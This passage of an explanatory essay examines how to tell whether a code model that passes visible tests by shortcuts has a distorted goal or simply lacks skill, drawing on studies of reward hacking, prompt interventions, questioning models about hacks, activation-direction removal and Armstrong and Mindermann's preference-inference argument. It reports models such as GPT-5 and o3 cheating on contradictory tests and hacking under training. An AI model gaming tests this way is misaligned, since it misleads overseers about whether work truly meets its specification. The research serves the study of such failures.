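A student that lacks time or has misunderstood the job should do the job better when the company helps it, while a student aiming at the visible tests may only get better at passing them. Zhong and colleagues saw both effects when they allowed several submissions with feedback. The average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. Because either effect could improve results on the visible tests, the company should measure the effect of extra attempts on tests that the student can't see.

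If encouraging a model improves its results, the model had ability it wasn't using. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" when building towers, and in another condition told it that its answer didn't matter. The first instruction improved the towers and the second made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed. A model that doesn't improve with encouragement may still have unused ability.

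More specific instructions had a much larger effect on cheating. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told it to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When the prompt also told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, it cheated 1% of the time. With the same addition, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the original tasks, so they hadn't made the models more skilled. GPT-5 seems to have been guessing that the user wanted the tests to pass. Since one instruction can correct that guess, it is at most a mild kind of distorted goal.

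The company can also let the student stop and flag a task for a person to review. Zhong and colleagues gave this option to models that normally had to keep submitting programs. GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option would help with the 35 tasks that Q couldn't do, where matched versions provide no evidence about its aim. A student that used the shortcut only because it had no better solution should often choose to stop if it can tell that it is failing, whereas one trying to pass the visible tests has no reason to stop.

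Finally, the company can train the student a little, as in Shah and colleagues' criterion for capability. Training can create a skill as well as reveal one, so the company needs to compare how much training the student needs with how much it takes to teach the task from scratch. If the student needs only 50 examples of refund code, but a model of the same size that has never seen billing code needs 5,000, the student already had most of the skill. Even then, the company can't be sure why the student hadn't used it. The examples may have changed its goal or strengthened a skill that was too weak to appear without help.

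### Asking about a finished program

People can often recognize bad work even if they couldn't have done better. To check whether its student can too, the company can show it a program, outside the job, and ask whether it meets the specification. If the student approves a program that is just a table of five answers, it may have handed in a similar table by honest mistake. If it rejects the table but keeps handing in similar ones, it isn't doing so by honest mistake.

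Beigi and colleagues asked their models three questions about hacks. The model saw only the task and the program, without test results or earlier reasoning. Its answers revealed more than the reasoning it wrote during the job. About a third of its ability to explain how exploits worked, as measured by these questions, didn't appear in that reasoning.

The model's answers also predicted later hacking. Beigi and colleagues examined versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but could already answer all three questions well about many hacks. After 20 more training steps on the flawed tests, these versions hacked 37% of the time on average. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but answered poorly reached only 25%.

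A model can know that a shortcut exists without preferring it. Of the models compared at around 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 was best at recognizing hacks but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models. A student may also recognize that its program is wrong but submit it because it has no better one, so its answers are most useful on tasks it can do.

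The main danger with a small student is that it can't judge programs at all, so the company should include some programs it knows are right. A student that approves 95% of both the wrong programs and the right ones can't tell them apart, so its approval of a table of answers doesn't show a specific confusion about such tables.

Asking about a program is better than asking about the student's motives, because the company can check the answer. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and recommended that official evaluations of deception prioritize what models do over what they report about themselves. They found that tests of self-knowledge did not reliably distinguish self-knowledge from memorized text.

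### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to find the part of a model's internal activity that a shortcut depends on and remove it. Beigi and colleagues did this with the model they had questioned. They recorded its activity just before it answered each question about a program, and had two other AI models score the answers. For each of the three abilities, they subtracted the average activity before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. To remove it while the model worked, they changed the activity h at one layer of the network to

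h′ = h − α (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

where v is the direction and α sets how strongly they removed it.

This intervention cut hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary programming. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled scores had smaller effects on hacking. When Beigi and colleagues instead removed directions associated with success at programming, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 61% to 44% and hacking fell less. If the hacks had been failed attempts at honest programs, interfering with the model's representation of the tests should have made little difference to them.

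But ordinary failures rose, so the intervention didn't simply turn hacks into honest solutions. The model may have been unable to solve many of the tasks it had been hacking, so it failed them without the shortcut. Or the intervention may have damaged something the model also needed for honest work under test conditions, since programs that met only part of the specification became rarer too. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to how the model behaves when a test will judge its work, but they don't claim to have found a clean remedy. Repeating the experiment separately on tasks the model could and couldn't solve would help distinguish the two explanations.

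### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

More tests of behaviour can't remove the ambiguity entirely. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. The paper is about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, but its argument applies to any agent.

It divides an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, and it contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair of planner and reward function explains the agent's behaviour if

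p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes this equation true. The proof is very short: choose a planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour, given the right deficiencies. All of these explanations fit everything Q did:

- Q wants to meet the specification, but loses much of its skill whenever the tests have a gap.
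- Q wants to pass the visible tests and is good at it.
- Q wants to fail the visible tests, but always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- Q wants to write exactly the programs it wrote, and does so perfectly.
- Q wants nothing, and just produces those programs.

Watching Q on more tasks wouldn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

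Choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to generate the agent's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two explanations of Q add almost nothing to such a description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that Q wants to fail is almost exactly as simple as the explanation that Q wants to pass, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. Taking computing time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

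They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated than these degenerate ones, because human biases take so much detail to describe. This argument may not apply to a small student with a crude proxy. But even if "Q wants to pass the visible tests" is a short explanation, simplicity is still no reason to prefer it to its reverse.

People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly competent behaviour. The company needs such assumptions too. If it assumes that the student's skill at refunds doesn't depend on whether a test checks them, it can reject the Q that loses its skill. If it assumes that the student doesn't systematically work against its own aims, it can reject the perverse Q.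 Neither assumption follows from the results, but both are easy to accept for a model whose training the company knows.

Interventions help because they let the company rely on weaker assumptions. When it states the missing requirement in both versions of a task, it no longer has to assume that the student would have noticed the requirement unprompted. It only has to assume that the student doesn't lose the ability to write the code when there is no test.

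Looking inside an agent provides information that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, though Bob's confidence suggests that his may be even better, and she calls his bet. She may want money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect his cards to win. Reading the procedure in her head could help us tell which. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, that would suggest she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, that would suggest she wants to flatter him.

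This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of that chance. The same caution applies to the directions that Beigi and colleagues removed, because their names come from other models' scores of the answers. Removing the directions affected hacking, which gives those names some support but doesn't show that the directions mean exactly what the names suggest.

### Cases where there may be no answer

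Some researchers doubt that the distinction is usable in most real cases. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, notes that a wrong goal often comes with a failure of skill. Her example is an image classifier that learned to call a tumour malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. We can describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal of finding rulers, or as lacking the skill to recognize malignant tumours. Both descriptions are true unless the classifier can also recognize malignant tumours without a ruler.

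Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the DeepMind study of goal misgeneralization, said in an interview quoted by Hadshar that it is sometimes a judgment call whether a language model's false statement exploits a flawed training objective or is just a failure of ability. She also thought that the known examples of goal misgeneralization showed only patterns of behaviour, and that the systems might have been following a wrong rule of thumb rather than a goal.

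A learned goal can also be partly wrong. In a simulated world built by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, though fewer than before, when it should have been collecting apples. Its behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields, so neither fully describes what it had learned.

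The symptoms of a failure don't identify its cause, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also warn in *EvalSafetyGap* when they survey the ways a proxy can diverge from its target. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for both goal misgeneralization and reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards these failures but comes from studies with significant weaknesses, especially in how closely their artificial settings resemble real use.

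The doubts are justified for tasks that a student can't do, but less so for tasks it has shown it can do. Inability isn't a good explanation for Q's choice of the shortcut on 35 tasks that it had solved before. Smaller students can do fewer tasks, so the company can classify fewer of their failures.

### What each view predicts

The table gives the results that each view would lead the company to expect, if the distorted goal is to pass the visible tests.

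| Test | Harmless incompetence | Distorted goal | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task without a shortcut | Fails the tasks for which it lacks the skill | Solves some tasks that it fails when a shortcut exists | Solves a selection that changes from run to run |
| Matched tasks, shortcut open and closed | Solves about as many either way | Solves fewer with the shortcut open, including tasks it can do | Solves about as many either way, but not the same ones |
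| Repeated runs | Makes scattered slips, and repeats the same error where a skill is missing | Fails in ways that keep passing the visible tests, perhaps by different methods | Makes errors that mostly disappear when averaged |
| More time, help or training | Improves on hidden tests and often accepts an honest way out | Improves mainly on visible tests and rarely accepts a way out | Succeeds more often with more attempts, but longer attempts may scatter more |
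| Questions about a finished program | Approves its own wrong programs, or admits that it has no better one | Often recognizes a wrong program and submits it anyway, if it is able to judge | Gives answers that don't predict what it submits |
| Removal of internal directions about the tests | Makes much the same mistakes as before | Uses the shortcut less and solves more of the tasks within its ability | Fails about as often, with no particular kind of error becoming rarer |
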